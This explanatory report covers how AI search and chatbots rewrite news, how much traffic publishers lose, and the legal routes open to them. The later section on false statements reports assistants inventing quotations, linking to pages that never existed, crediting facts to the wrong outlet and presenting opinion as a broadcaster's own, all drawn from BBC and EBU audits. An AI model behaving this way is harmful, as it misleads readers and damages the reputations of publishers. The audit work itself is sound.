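# Rights and recourse of news publishers whose work is rewritten by AI search engines and assistants

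## How AI services turn news articles into answers

Search engines, chatbots and phone software now answer readers with text that an AI model writes from news articles. A reader who gets such an answer may never visit the publisher's site, or may see the publisher's name beside a statement the publisher never made. News publishers are looking for ways to refuse this use of their work, charge for it, and hold someone responsible for errors in the answers. Courts and regulators made much of the relevant law in 2025 and 2026, and a good deal of it is still unsettled.

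In this report, a publisher is an organisation that produces news and makes it available online. *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), a decision about Google by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), uses the word more broadly to cover anyone who puts content on the web. An AI intermediary is a service that stands between publisher and reader and uses AI to summarise or retitle the publisher's work, or to answer questions from it.

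### From crawler to answer

In an invented example, the Eastholme Courier, a weekly newspaper with four reporters, discovers that the town council paid a contractor £410,000 to inspect the fire doors in eleven schools, and that nobody inspected them. One reporter spends four months on records requests and school visits for the story, and the paper pays a libel lawyer. The Courier puts the story online on a Thursday morning.

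Soon a crawler, a program that fetches web pages so that a company can index or otherwise use them, copies the whole article. The Courier has some control over this, because a site can post a file called robots.txt that tells crawlers which pages they may fetch. It can also see the visit, since its server logs each request and the big companies' crawlers identify themselves by name, but the log doesn't show what happens to the copy afterwards.

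OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses several programs to gather web pages. GPTBot collects text for training, OAI-SearchBot collects pages for ChatGPT's search answers, and ChatGPT-User fetches a page when a user's question calls for it. But if a site allows both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes, and it warns that robots.txt rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User because a user triggers the fetch. Anthropic, another AI developer, also uses separate crawlers for training and search, according to specification.website's *robots.txt for AI crawlers*. Google uses the same crawl for its AI search features and its ordinary results, so the Courier cannot block that crawler without losing its place in Google Search.

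The copy goes into an index, a store of pages arranged so that a search engine can find them. Google decides what enters its index and how high each page ranks. The Courier can use Search Console, Google's free tool for site owners, to check whether its article was indexed. According to Google's current guide for website owners, a page can appear in the AI features only if Google has indexed it and is allowed to show it with a snippet, the line or two of text under a search result. The site must also not have opted out of those features in Search Console.

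A company may also use the article to train a model, which means using text to set the model's parameters, the many numbers that determine what it writes. Fine-tuning is later training for a narrower purpose, such as composing search answers. Training on the Courier's story shifts the parameters only slightly, and the model may never be able to reproduce a sentence of it. Google says its Search models use crawlable content "to learn patterns". The company chooses the training text and does not notify the Courier.

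The Courier also cannot withdraw its article from a model already trained on it. Google told the CMA that it could keep withheld content out of later fine-tuning of its search models but could not feasibly remove what it had already put into them, and the CMA did not ask it to. The article can also reach a model through an open-source dataset compiled by someone else. Publishers asked the CMA to prevent this for content they had withheld, but it declined, reasoning that such datasets are open to anyone.

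On Saturday a parent in Eastholme asks Google whether the fire doors in the town's schools are safe. A model that finished training in the spring has learned nothing from Thursday's paper. The service therefore uses grounding, also called retrieval-augmented generation, in which it fetches pages when the question is asked and has the model write its answer from them. Google's version starts with "query fan-out", in which the model generates several related searches and runs them at once. Google gives the example of a question about a lawn full of weeds, which might lead to searches for "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". The parent's question might lead to one search for the council's inspection contract and another for fire-door rules in schools. Google's ranking systems pick the pages. If the Courier finds out that its page was picked, it does so later, from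 a number in a report.

Grounding is therefore the use that matters most for news from day to day. A company can train a model once on an old archive, but it needs new articles to answer questions about current events. Google has argued that, in its products outside Search, publishers should not be free to accept one use and refuse the other. It told the CMA that a publisher that accepted grounding for the traffic but refused training would be "free-riding", because training makes the products possible. Publishers more often make that accusation against AI companies.

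The model then writes an answer, perhaps three sentences that merge the Courier's findings with a council press release. No editor at either company reads it before the parent does. Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* warns that these answers "can and will make mistakes" and advises users to check important information in more than one place. To see how the model used its story, the Courier has to ask Google the same question, and it may get different wording from the parent's.

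Google adds links last, choosing pages that support the answer. The Courier may get the first link, or none if a regional site rewrote the story on Friday and ranks higher. What publishers can see has improved most at this stage. In June 2026, Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* announced figures on how often a site's pages appear in AI answers, which pages appear and in which countries. Google's current guide also directs site owners to click-through rates (the share of a link's appearances that lead to a click) and to the share of answers on a topic that linked to their site.

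### What each kind of product does to the article

AI Overviews are generated summaries that Google places above the ordinary search results, where the first link used to be. AI Mode is Google's conversational search, which splits a question into several searches and returns one written answer. Both combine facts from several articles into a single text. In June 2026 Google reported that AI Overviews had over 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode had over one billion. Readers cannot switch AI Overviews off, but after searching they can apply a filter that leaves only text links. The two products are becoming less distinct, and Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, spoke of "one seamless search experience" across them.

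Chatbots with web search move a step further from the list of links. They may answer from their parameters alone or base the answer on pages they fetch, and a follow-up question leads to another answer in the same window. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in late September 2026, by OpenAI's count (Rocha, 2026, *1,2 mil milhões de pessoas usam o ChatGPT todas as semanas*), and a report in early December gave about the same figure (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). Google's chatbot, the Gemini app, passed one billion monthly users in October, up from 650 million a year before (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). The weekly and monthly counts are not directly comparable, and all of them include people who use the chatbots for homework or code and never ask about the news.

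Phone notification summaries are made from alerts sent by the publisher's own app. Software on the phone (Apple's is the best-known example) condenses an alert, often together with others, into a line or so. No crawler is involved, so a robots.txt file can't prevent this. The summary appears next to the publisher's icon, and the publisher has no copy of it. If the Courier's alert reads "Council paid for fire-door checks that never happened" and the phone shortens it to "Council fire-door checks never paid for", the reader will reasonably assume that the Courier wrote the shortened version.

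Generated headlines in news feeds alter an article the least, since they replace only its title. A feed such as Google's Discover, which shows phone users articles they have not searched for, can put a machine-written headline in place of the editor's. The link still leads to the article, so the publisher may keep the visit, but the reader arrives with expectations set by the new headline. Google also runs AI Overviews inside Discover, so one feed can both retitle an article and summarise it.

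### Indexing in return for visits

Before AI search engines and assistants, publishers let search engines copy their pages into an index and display a headline and a short extract. In return, search engines sent them readers, whom they could show advertisements or persuade to subscribe. Nobody negotiated these terms, and most publishers had no contract recording them. Several respondents to the CMA's consultation argued that publishers had consented to crawling only so that search results could display and link to their content, and that use in generative AI goes beyond that purpose.

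The exchange depended on the extract being incomplete. A snippet about the fire doors gives the parent a reason to open the article, whereas an answer that names the contractor, the sum and the schools removes most of that reason. The difference is one of degree. Some stories consist of a single fact, which a headline has always been enough to convey, and Google was already showing longer extracts, called featured snippets, at the top of its results before it had AI Overviews. Generated answers can also convey the substance of a long investigation, and can combine several publishers' work so that the reader needs none of their articles.

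The visits a publisher gets from search equal the number of searches that display its link, multiplied by the share of those that end in a click. Google stresses the number of searches, while publishers point to the share that end in a click. In October 2026 Pichai said that AI was driving search queries and that their yearly growth was the fastest in five years, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). But if AI answers cut the click share by a third, searches that display the publisher's link must rise by half to keep visits level. More searches therefore do not prove more visits, a distinction that The Decoder, a technology news site, drew when Google made the same point about its summer results. Measurements of how far the click share has fallen are contested.

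### Three complaints and the usual replies

Publishers complain of lost visits, unpaid use and damage to their reputation. An answer can give grounds for one of these complaints and not the others, though people often conflate them. An accurate, properly credited answer about the fire doors still takes readers away from the Courier. A garbled notification may not lose the paper any readers but may make it look careless, or worse if the notification accuses the wrong contractor.

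AI companies can use publishers' work without payment even when no reader is involved. When publishers asked for control over fine-tuning, Google objected that fine-tuning had no connection with lost traffic. That may well be right, but it doesn't address the complaint about unpaid use. The CMA held that fine-tuning was an important use of publishers' content and required that publishers have control over it. The revenue of the companies involved also gives the complaint some force. Xinhua reported that Google's revenue from search and related services rose 12 percent in a year to $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* reported that advertising in ChatGPT was bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year less than 200 days after its launch. Neither figure shows how much of the revenue depends on news, which is one reason the two sides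 find it hard to agree on a price.

The platforms reply, first, that they send traffic to websites. Google says it designs its AI features to help people find and visit websites, and it has added more links within the text of answers, previews of the linked sites and labels for publications the user subscribes to. The second reply is that readers benefit. Google's *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* refers to protecting Search "for people who want information quickly", and the parent in Eastholme is plainly one of them. It would be odd to make her read 1,800 words to learn whether her child's school is safe. The third reply is that nobody owns facts. Copyright protects a reporter's wording, but anyone may repeat the facts the reporter found.

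This last reply is the strongest in law, at least where the answer really rewords the article, but it doesn't solve the economic problem. Although nobody owns the fact that the inspections never took place, a reporter had to spend four months establishing it, and the Courier paid her salary hoping readers would come to the Courier to learn it.

### The routes open to a publisher

A publisher in the Courier's position can refuse to let AI services use its articles, complain to a regulator, sue, or license the articles to an AI company for a fee. To refuse, it can tell crawlers to stay away or use the settings that some AI intermediaries provide, but it then gives up any visits the answers would have sent. A regulator can change the terms for everyone at once. On 3 June 2026, the CMA decided to require Google to let publishers withhold their content from its generative AI without a penalty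 in the ordinary search results. A lawsuit can rest on copyright, competition law or, where an answer is false and damaging, defamation, but few weekly newspapers can afford to sue Google.

The price publishers can get for their articles depends on whether AI companies can obtain them in other ways, since a company has little reason to pay for what it can take for free. The CMA therefore expects its rule to strengthen publishers' bargaining position. Some respondents to its consultation doubted this, arguing that AI Overviews are now so prominent that publishers may feel unable to leave them, even if the settings allow it.

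## How much traffic AI answers take from news sites

When Google puts an AI summary above its results, fewer people click on the links below it, and the better studies roughly agree on the size of the drop. A news site's total loss of traffic is harder to establish because it also depends on how often summaries appear when people search for news and how much of the site's audience comes from search. People on both sides quote one of these numbers as if it were the whole loss, for example by treating a 40 percent fall in clicks on some searches as a 40 percent fall in readers.

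### Multiplying the numbers

Suppose Google shows a summary on 20 of every 100 searches, and people click a result in 15 percent of searches without a summary but only 8 percent of searches with one. With no summaries at all, the 100 searches would produce 15 clicks. With summaries on 20 of them, the other 80 produce 12 clicks and those 20 produce 1.6, for a total of 13.6. That is a loss of 1.4 clicks, or about 9.3 percent. If a site's search visits fall by the same proportion and search supplies 40 percent of its visits, its total visits fall by about 3.7 percent.

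The loss equals the summary rate times the proportional fall in clicks times the search share, or 0.20 × 0.467 × 0.40 = 0.037. Doubling any one of these numbers doubles the loss.

| Summaries appear on | Clicks on those searches fall by | Search supplies | All visits fall by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of searches | 47% | 40% of visits | 3.7% |
| 40% of searches | 47% | 40% of visits | 7.5% |
| 20% of searches | 60% | 40% of visits | 4.8% |
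| 20% of searches | 47% | 20% of visits | 1.9% |
| 40% of searches | 60% | 40% of visits | 9.6% |

The formula assumes that people search as often as before and that the affected searches would otherwise have produced as many clicks as the rest. It also requires the share of the site's visits that came from search before the summaries arrived. A site that has already lost half its search visits has a smaller search share today, so using today's share would understate the loss.

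### How often a news search gets a summary

Estimates of how often searches return an AI summary range from under 10 percent to nearly 100 percent, mostly because researchers tested different searches. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026) reports summaries on 97 percent of a prepared set of 499 English queries, but a publisher can infer very little from that figure about what its own readers see.

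Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) come closest to a measurement for news in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, they ran 55,393 queries that were trending in the United States through Google, and 13.7 percent returned an AI summary. The rate was 7.5 percent for politics, 9.6 percent for law and government, and 26.2 percent for business and finance. Google says it withholds summaries on sensitive or rapidly evolving topics, which include much of the news. It doesn't always do so, since 32.1 percent of the queries returned a summary on the day the Artemis II moon mission launched.

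The wording of a query mattered even more than its subject. Questions produced a summary 64.7 percent of the time, while other queries did so 9.5 percent of the time. Someone who types "Eastholme council" will probably see ordinary links. The parent who asks whether the fire doors are safe, a question the Courier's four months of work would have answered, is much more likely to get an AI answer.

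A list of trending queries leaves out rare, wordy questions like hers, and more than half the queries on this list were about sport, so 13.7 percent may well be too low for news. Two studies of people's browsing found summaries on 18 percent of searches in March 2025 and about 41 percent in early 2026. But the studies covered searches on every subject and tracked different groups of people, so they don't give a rate for news either.

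### What a summary does to clicks

The 15 and 8 percent in the worked example are from data published in July 2025 by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Software on the devices of 900 US adults recorded their browsing throughout March 2025, including 68,879 distinct Google queries. People clicked a search result on 15 percent of visits to pages without an AI summary and on 8 percent of visits to pages with one. They clicked a source cited in the summary on about 1 percent of visits to pages with one. They stopped browsing altogether after 26 percent of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16 percent for pages without one.

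The researchers note that this is a correlation. Google tends to show summaries for questions with short answers, and people might click less on those results even without a summary. The gap remained after statistical controls for the length and form of the query and for each person's habits. Pew also relied on results pages it fetched again on 10 and 11 April, so some may have differed from what its panellists saw in March.

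An experiment can avoid the first problem. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer and had them install a browser extension. For 374 of them, chosen at random, the extension removed every AI Overview before it appeared and moved the other results up. Another 396 saw Google as usual, and the rest went to AI Mode. They observed each person for up to two weeks in January and February 2026. Over 95 percent of the people in the two main groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

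According to PPC Land, an advertising trade site, the paper's June 2026 revision reports that on searches where Google meant to show a summary, people who saw it clicked through to outside websites 0.37 times per search, compared with 0.62 for people who didn't, a 39.8 percent drop. The two groups behaved alike on searches where Google had no summary to show, as one would expect if the summary caused the difference. The effect came almost entirely from summaries at the very top of the page, where Google puts most of them.

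The experiment shows that a summary causes people to click less. Its click rates are very different from Pew's, probably because Pew counted only the next page a person opened, and only if it matched a link on the refetched results page. But the proportional falls are close, at 47 and 40 percent, which is reassuring given how different the methods are. Neither study isolates news, and the experiment also leaves out phones, where a summary can fill the screen.

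People in the AI Mode group clicked even less, 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.53 across all searches in the ordinary group. But many of them dropped out or found ways around the extension, so Agarwal and Sen treat that comparison as exploratory.

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) examines search traffic to a single large site, Wikipedia. Google made AI Overviews standard in the United States in May 2024 but not in Germany or France until later, so the study compares search visits to English articles with visits to the same articles in German and French. Each comparison covers about half a million pairs of articles from December 2023 to December 2024. English visits fell by 5.45 percent relative to German and 4.82 percent relative to French. This is evidence that AI Overviews reduced visits if traffic to the three editions would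 otherwise have moved together, as it had in the five months before the US launch.

Those figures are averages that include many readers who never saw a summary. Only about 40 percent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If American readers accounted for the whole fall, their search visits would have dropped by about 12 to 14 percent. The effect on newspapers could be smaller or larger than on Wikipedia, because an encyclopedia's facts are easy to summarise but Google cites Wikipedia very often.

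Search-marketing firms report larger losses. Ahrefs put the loss for the top-ranked page at 34.5 percent in April 2025 and 58 percent in February 2026. Seer Interactive found that click-through rates for its clients' unpaid links, on queries with summaries, fell 61 percent between June 2024 and September 2025. These figures are correlations, and something besides the summaries probably affected Seer's data, because Seer found that clicks on advertisements fell even further, by 68 percent, whereas the randomised experiment found no effect on advertisements.

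### How many readers arrive through search

Chartbeat, whose software counts readers for thousands of publishers, has the longest public data series on this. Search engines supplied 12 percent of North American publishers' page views in the third quarter of 2026, down from 21 percent a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Search drops to 12% of North American publisher pageviews, Chartbeat finds*). The share fell from 19 to 13 percent in Northern Europe and from 53 to 33 percent in Central Asia. Africa was the only one of the ten regions where it rose.

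Chartbeat's 12 percent is search's share of page views, not visits, so it makes search look less important than it is and the 40 percent in the worked example look too high. A reader who arrives from Google and opens three more articles adds one page view to search and three to the site's internal traffic. Chartbeat's *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* (2026) puts internal traffic at about 41 percent of page views on news and media sites. If that holds in North America, search starts about a fifth of visits there. Using Similarweb's traffic estimates for 13 large French and British news sites, Smyrnaios's *Quel impact des IA Google sur le trafic des sites d'information ?* (2026) found that search brought between a third and nearly half of the audience.

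Southern (2026), in *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers*, points out that search's share of traffic can drop without search sending fewer readers, if other sources grow. But Chartbeat says total traffic across its network has held steady. If that is true of North America, the drop in search's share from 21 to 12 percent means that search page views there fell by roughly 43 percent.

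### Publishers' losses are larger than the studies predict

That fall is much bigger than the click studies can explain. If summaries appear on 13.7 percent of news searches and cut clicks by 39.8 percent, a site loses between 5 and 6 percent of its search visits. That is about 2 percent of all its visits if search supplies 40 percent of them. If summaries appear on 41 percent of searches, as in the experiment, the site loses about 16 percent of its search visits and 6.5 percent of all visits.

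Publishers are losing several times as much. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026), drawing on Chartbeat data, reported that page views from Google Search fell 34 percent between December 2024 and December 2025. *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* (Southern, 2026) reported that the annual decline had reached 40 percent by September 2026. At the rate the experiment measured, AI Overviews could cause a 40 percent fall on their own only if they appeared on every search and had been absent the year before, but they were already appearing then.

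The timing also only partly fits the theory that AI Overviews caused the decline. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that search referrals to news publishers were stable up to May 2024, when AI Overviews launched in the United States. But Chartbeat's North American share then held at 20 or 21 percent through the first three quarters of 2025, more than a year after the launch, before dropping to 16 percent and then 13. Google may have started showing summaries on many more searches at that point, which would be consistent with the browsing studies. It may also have changed its rankings, or readers may have taken their questions to AI Mode and chatbots. Nobody outside Google can separate these causes with the data now public.

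Individual publishers' figures need the same caution. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites a 55 percent fall in Business Insider's search traffic between April 2022 and April 2025, but two of those three years came before AI Overviews launched. A survey of premium publishers by the trade body Digital Content Next, which Xu and colleagues cite, covers eight weeks in mid-2025, after the launch. It found a smaller fall in Google referrals, a median of 10 percent compared with the year before.

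Smaller publishers have lost a larger share of their search traffic. Over two years, search referrals fell 60 percent for publishers with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day, 47 percent for those with 10,000 to 100,000 and 22 percent for larger ones, according to Axios. A four-reporter weekly such as the Courier is probably in the first group. Total page views across Chartbeat's publishers fell only 6 percent between 2024 and 2025, which Axios calls normal for a year with fewer elections. Readers who come directly, by email or through an app have replaced much of the lost search traffic, but a small paper has fewer of them.

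### France after 22 July 2026

Journal du Net's *Google lance AI Overviews en France sans concertation avec les éditeurs* (2026) reported that Google launched AI Overviews and AI Mode in France on 22 July 2026 without consulting publishers, who feared for their traffic and payments.

Fernandez (2026), in *AI Overviews*, summarises an Ahrefs study that compared search traffic to 963 websites of all kinds in the 28 days before the launch and the nine days after. The median site's click-through rate fell 5.7 percent and its clicks fell 8.8 percent. Among sites where summaries appeared on more than a fifth of queries, the median click-through rate fell 23.1 percent. This larger drop at more exposed sites is consistent with the summaries being the cause. However, the nine days after the launch are a poor sample because they fell at the end of July, when many people in France are about to go on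 holiday. Clicks also fell further than click-through rates, which suggests that Google was showing the sites' links less often as well.

Smyrnaios compared seven French news titles with six British ones from July 2025 to September 2026 and concludes that the launch of AI Overviews in France produced no shock specific to that country. The French titles' search visits fell by a median of 26.4 percent in the year to September, while the British titles, whose readers had had AI Overviews for much longer, lost 31.6 percent. The French titles' total visits began to fall in April, three months before the launch and just after a Google ranking update in which 239 French sites lost positions and 17 gained them.

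I don't think that shows the summaries did no harm. Britain also had AI Overviews, so the comparison doesn't establish what would have happened in France without them. If they were spreading in Britain over the same summer, the comparison would hide an effect that occurred in both countries. The sample is also small, and France's search losses were ten points worse than Britain's in August but smaller than Britain's in September.

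In his third test, he checked 161 individual queries that bring traffic to three large French news sites, first in July and again in September. The share of clicks coming from queries with an AI Overview rose from 0.3 to 19 percent, but the summaries appeared mostly when people were looking for a service or a brand ("amazon", "meteo paris"). For queries seeking information, the share was 2.9 percent, and none of the 12 queries that produced a summary concerned current events. For Le Figaro, the query "programme tv" alone brought 361,000 clicks in September, more than its ten biggest information queries combined. This suggests that the summaries threaten the television listings that help pay for a newsroom more than its news. However, the method counts only clicks that still happen, so it would largely miss queries where the summary had already given everyone what they needed.

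Le Monde said in September that its audience had not dropped since AI Overviews launched, though Southern (2026), in *Le Monde Says AI Overviews Haven't Hurt Its Audience So Far*, notes that app traffic and subscriber growth make this harder to interpret. Other French outlets describe a sharp fall in visits from Google, according to OUR(S)'s *Google AI Overviews met les sites d'information en difficulté*. Both accounts could be right, since a newspaper whose subscribers open its app depends less on Google than one that relies on occasional readers.

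### Google's reply

Google says that the total clicks it sends to websites have stayed stable, that the clicks are now of better quality, and that the studies showing otherwise are badly done.

Google's claim about total clicks got some outside support in August 2025, when Search Engine Roundtable's *Chartbeat* (2025) reported that search's share of traffic to major news publishers had been stable over the previous year. The article called this the first study to back Google. Chartbeat's figures no longer support the claim, since they now show the steep falls described above.

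Even if the claim is true, news publishers could still be losing traffic, because Google could send out as many clicks as ever while sending fewer to newspapers and more to forums or shops. In the experiment, people who saw summaries searched no more often than people who didn't, so extra searches did not make up for the lost clicks. But the experiment lasted two weeks, which is too short to rule out a slower change in habits.

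Broader measures of web traffic don't show how much traffic AI answers take from news sites. UCLA Anderson Review cites an analysis of Similarweb data in which as many as 68 percent of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to a website. Rijo (2026), in *Open web traffic drops 12% since 2022 despite 24% more users*, reports a 12.2 percent fall in visits to the top million sites since 2022, and lists AI answers, apps and an unusually high pandemic baseline among the possible causes.

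Liz Reid, who runs Google's search products, has described clicks from AI Overviews as "higher-quality clicks". If summaries mainly removed visits from people who would have left at once, the remaining visits should show more engagement. Agarwal and Sen checked how often people left a site within seconds, how often they hit the back button and how long they stayed, and found no difference between the groups. They did not measure subscriptions or purchases, which matter more to a publisher than time on a page. Google could still be right about those, but it would need to show the figures.

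Google dismissed the Pew study for "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land. The criticism has some merit, since Pew's design cannot prove causation, but it does not apply to the randomised experiment, which found nearly the same proportional fall.

Google has the data that would settle most of this. Site owners can see their own appearances and clicks in Search Console, but they cannot tell from one site's numbers how many clicks it would have had without the summary. Google could run the same kind of experiment on a much larger scale, comparing news searches with and without summaries on both phones and desktops. It has not published such a comparison, or a count of clicks to news sites over time. The CMA's rule requires Google to give publishers better click data, which will help them see their own traffic but not work out how much they would have had without summaries.

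### What chatbots and citations send back

Few readers follow the links in AI answers. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, links inside AI Overviews accounted for about 8 percent of all clicks. News sites also compete with other sites for those links. BDM's *AI Overviews* (2026) reported that in a test of 25,000 French queries, Wikipedia got more citations than all French press titles combined, and that celebrity and women's magazines did best among press titles.

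Chatbots send even less traffic. Page views from ChatGPT more than tripled between December 2024 and December 2025, yet all chatbots together still supplied under 1 percent of publishers' page views, according to Axios. If a site got 20 of every 100 page views from Google Search, a 34 percent fall in those views would remove about seven, while chatbots would supply less than one. The chatbot count may be somewhat low, since a visit from a phone app can arrive with no record of its source, and Chartbeat would then group it with visits from emails and private messages. That category grew from about 7 percent of traffic in 2024 to 10 percent in January 2026, but nobody knows how much of the growth came from chatbots.

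In Chartbeat's data, news sites get more page views from AI services than any other kind of site, but the lowest engagement per article. Axios interprets this to mean that people click through to check a fact and then leave. A reader who asks ChatGPT about the fire doors instead of searching Google never sees a results page, so the visit the Courier might have had is missing from both referral counts and click-through rates.

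## False statements and altered headlines under a publisher's name

Suppose a chatbot tells the parent in Eastholme that, according to the Courier, the contractor forged its inspection certificates. The Courier's story never mentioned forgery. The contractor now has a grievance against the paper, which may not learn of the false claim until a solicitor's letter arrives, because the claim appeared only on the parent's screen.

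### How the errors arise

False statements credited to a news outlet often come from articles that were correct when published. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, collected many examples with the BBC. In one, from the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), Microsoft's assistant Copilot relied on a 2006 BBC article to say that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford.

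At other times the service finds the right article but misstates it. ChatGPT wrote that Merseyside Police had reopened a murder inquiry after a court cleared Peter Sullivan, who had spent more than 38 years in prison. The BBC article it cited said the new inquiry began while the appeal was still under way. The BBC journalist who checked the answer called it unfair to the police and thought it would lead to an editorial complaint.

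A model can also write from its training data when it should use the page it fetched. This probably happened in late May 2025, when ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope more than a month after his death and linked to Yle, Finland's public broadcaster. Copilot made the same mistake in an answer that also gave the date he died.

Invented quotations have a different cause. Language models write by predicting plausible words, and a union leader's comments on a pay cut are fairly predictable. When the BBC asked the AI search service Perplexity about a strike by Birmingham's bin collectors, the answer included a list of "Key Quotes". One reworded a real statement by the union's general secretary, and another, attributed to the council, seems to have been made up. Both carried links to BBC articles. Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT produced links to pages that had never existed, some on the broadcasters'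 own sites. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that readers who followed such a link on a divisive subject would think NRK had quietly deleted a story.

An AI assistant can attribute a correct fact to the wrong outlet because its sentence and the link beside it may come from different pages. Gemini told testers at the Canadian broadcaster CBC that "CBC News reports" had stressed climate change's role in the Los Angeles fires. The link went to NPR, the American public radio network, and none of the answer's five links led to CBC. The statement about the fires may well be right, but NPR loses the credit and CBC is held responsible for reporting it didn't do.

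When a summary omits whose opinion it is reporting, the opinion reads as fact. Copilot stated as fact a politician's view, from a Czech Radio interview, that NATO membership offers the best security guarantees in modern history. Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT itself among the critics of Viktor Orbán. SVT has to be impartial, so this error is worse for it than a wrong date. Gemini also answered a question about Elon Musk's alleged Nazi salute with material from a Radio France comedy segment, without mentioning that it was comedy.

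A platform that rewrites a headline already has the publisher's text and doesn't need to search for it, so the errors come from shortening the text.

The assistants rarely decline to answer, which makes such errors more likely. They refused 17 of the study's 3,113 questions, or 0.5 percent, compared with 3 percent in the BBC's earlier round. The EBU cites research in which OpenAI argues that training and testing reward a model for guessing when it is unsure.

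### What the BBC and the EBU measured

The BBC ran the first of the two studies in December 2024 and published it in February 2025. It asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 100 questions about the news, telling them to use BBC sources where possible, and journalists who knew the subjects reviewed the answers. Tobitt (2025), in *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies*, reported that 51 percent of the answers had significant problems and about nine in ten had at least some. Gemini had the highest rate of significant problems, at over 60 percent, and Perplexity the lowest, at just above 40 percent. Of 62 answers that quoted BBC articles, eight contained a quotation that was altered or missing from the page cited.

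The larger study involved 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages. In late May and early June 2025, each broadcaster put the same 30 questions, drawn from real audience searches, to the free versions of the same four assistants. Journalists scored 2,709 answers on five criteria: accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, opinion added under the broadcaster's name, and context. For each criterion, they recorded no problem, some problems or significant problems. The headline figure of 45 percent is the share of answers with a significant problem on at least one criterion.

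| Assistant | Answers scored | Significant problem of any kind | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 681 | 30% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 678 | 36% | 24% |
| Copilot | 675 | 37% | 15% |
| Gemini | 675 | 76% | 72% |
| All four | 2,709 | 45% | 31% |

Significant inaccuracies affected 20 percent of answers, so the 45 percent figure is not the share that were false. The rate of inaccuracies for each assistant was between 18 and 22 percent. Gemini's very poor overall score comes from its sourcing. It gave no link to a specific page in 42 percent of its answers, and in 54 percent it made wrong or unverifiable claims about its sources.

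Among answers that named a participating broadcaster as a source, 15 percent contained significant inaccuracies. This figure is quoted less often, but publishers should probably care about it most. In 6 percent of these answers, the assistant had added opinion that a reader could mistake for the broadcaster's own. Direct quotations were significantly wrong in 12 percent of the 1,053 answers that included them.

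These rates depend on how the broadcasters asked. Every question began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible", which few ordinary users would type, and the EBU suspects that this led Gemini to name broadcasters whose work it hadn't used. False attribution may therefore be rarer in everyday use. But the organisers had to choose the questions well in advance, so few were about breaking news, which assistants handle badly. Nearly half the answers on the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had significant problems other than sourcing, compared with 9 percent of those on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

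The markers also worked for the organisations whose reputations were at stake, and they marked no human-written answers for comparison. The share of answers with significant problems ranged from 26 percent at one broadcaster to 67 percent at another. Differences in language and in how strictly answers were marked may explain some of that spread. Broadcasters that normally block AI crawlers let them in for the test, so the study didn't test what happens to a publisher's name when it keeps its blocks on. The study left out AI Overviews, because Google often showed none for the chosen questions, and AI Mode, because it wasn't yet available outside the United States.

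In the BBC's own results, the share of responses with significant problems fell from 51 to 37 percent between the two rounds. Confusion of opinion with fact fell from 12 to 3 percent, but inaccuracy fell only from 31 to 25 percent. The first round used paid or business versions of three assistants and the second used free ones, which suggests that the real improvement was larger. But the second round was short of breaking stories, which suggests that the improvement was smaller.

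### Evidence from 2026

The EBU wanted to repeat the research on a rolling basis, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. But Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reported that the EBU was still quoting the October 2025 figures at a United Nations side event in July 2026. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are now several generations old, so the figures are poor evidence of how often errors occur today, though they are still good evidence of the kinds that occur.

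In a newer test, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, built queries from false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda*, reported that chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically, while the AI summaries above search results fared worse. The result is encouraging for chatbots, but resisting a known falsehood is a different skill from accurately reporting what a newspaper published.

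Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, described chatbots that got their facts right but failed on context and judgement, in ways that could lend legitimacy to conspiracy theories. If errors are shifting from facts to context and judgement, publishers will find them harder to complain about, because an editor can prove that a date is wrong but has to argue that an answer made the newspaper's reporting sound partisan.

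### Whom readers blame

Readers blame both the assistant and the outlet. *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong* (Ponsford, 2025) reports the results of a BBC survey of 2,000 UK adults. Asked who should be responsible, 36 percent said AI providers should ensure the quality of answers, 31 percent wanted the government or regulators to set and enforce rules, and 23 percent said news providers should answer for content carrying their name, even when an AI summary caused the error. When asked directly whether the news source should be held responsible, 35 percent agreed. The EBU adds that 42 percent said they would trust the original source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors.

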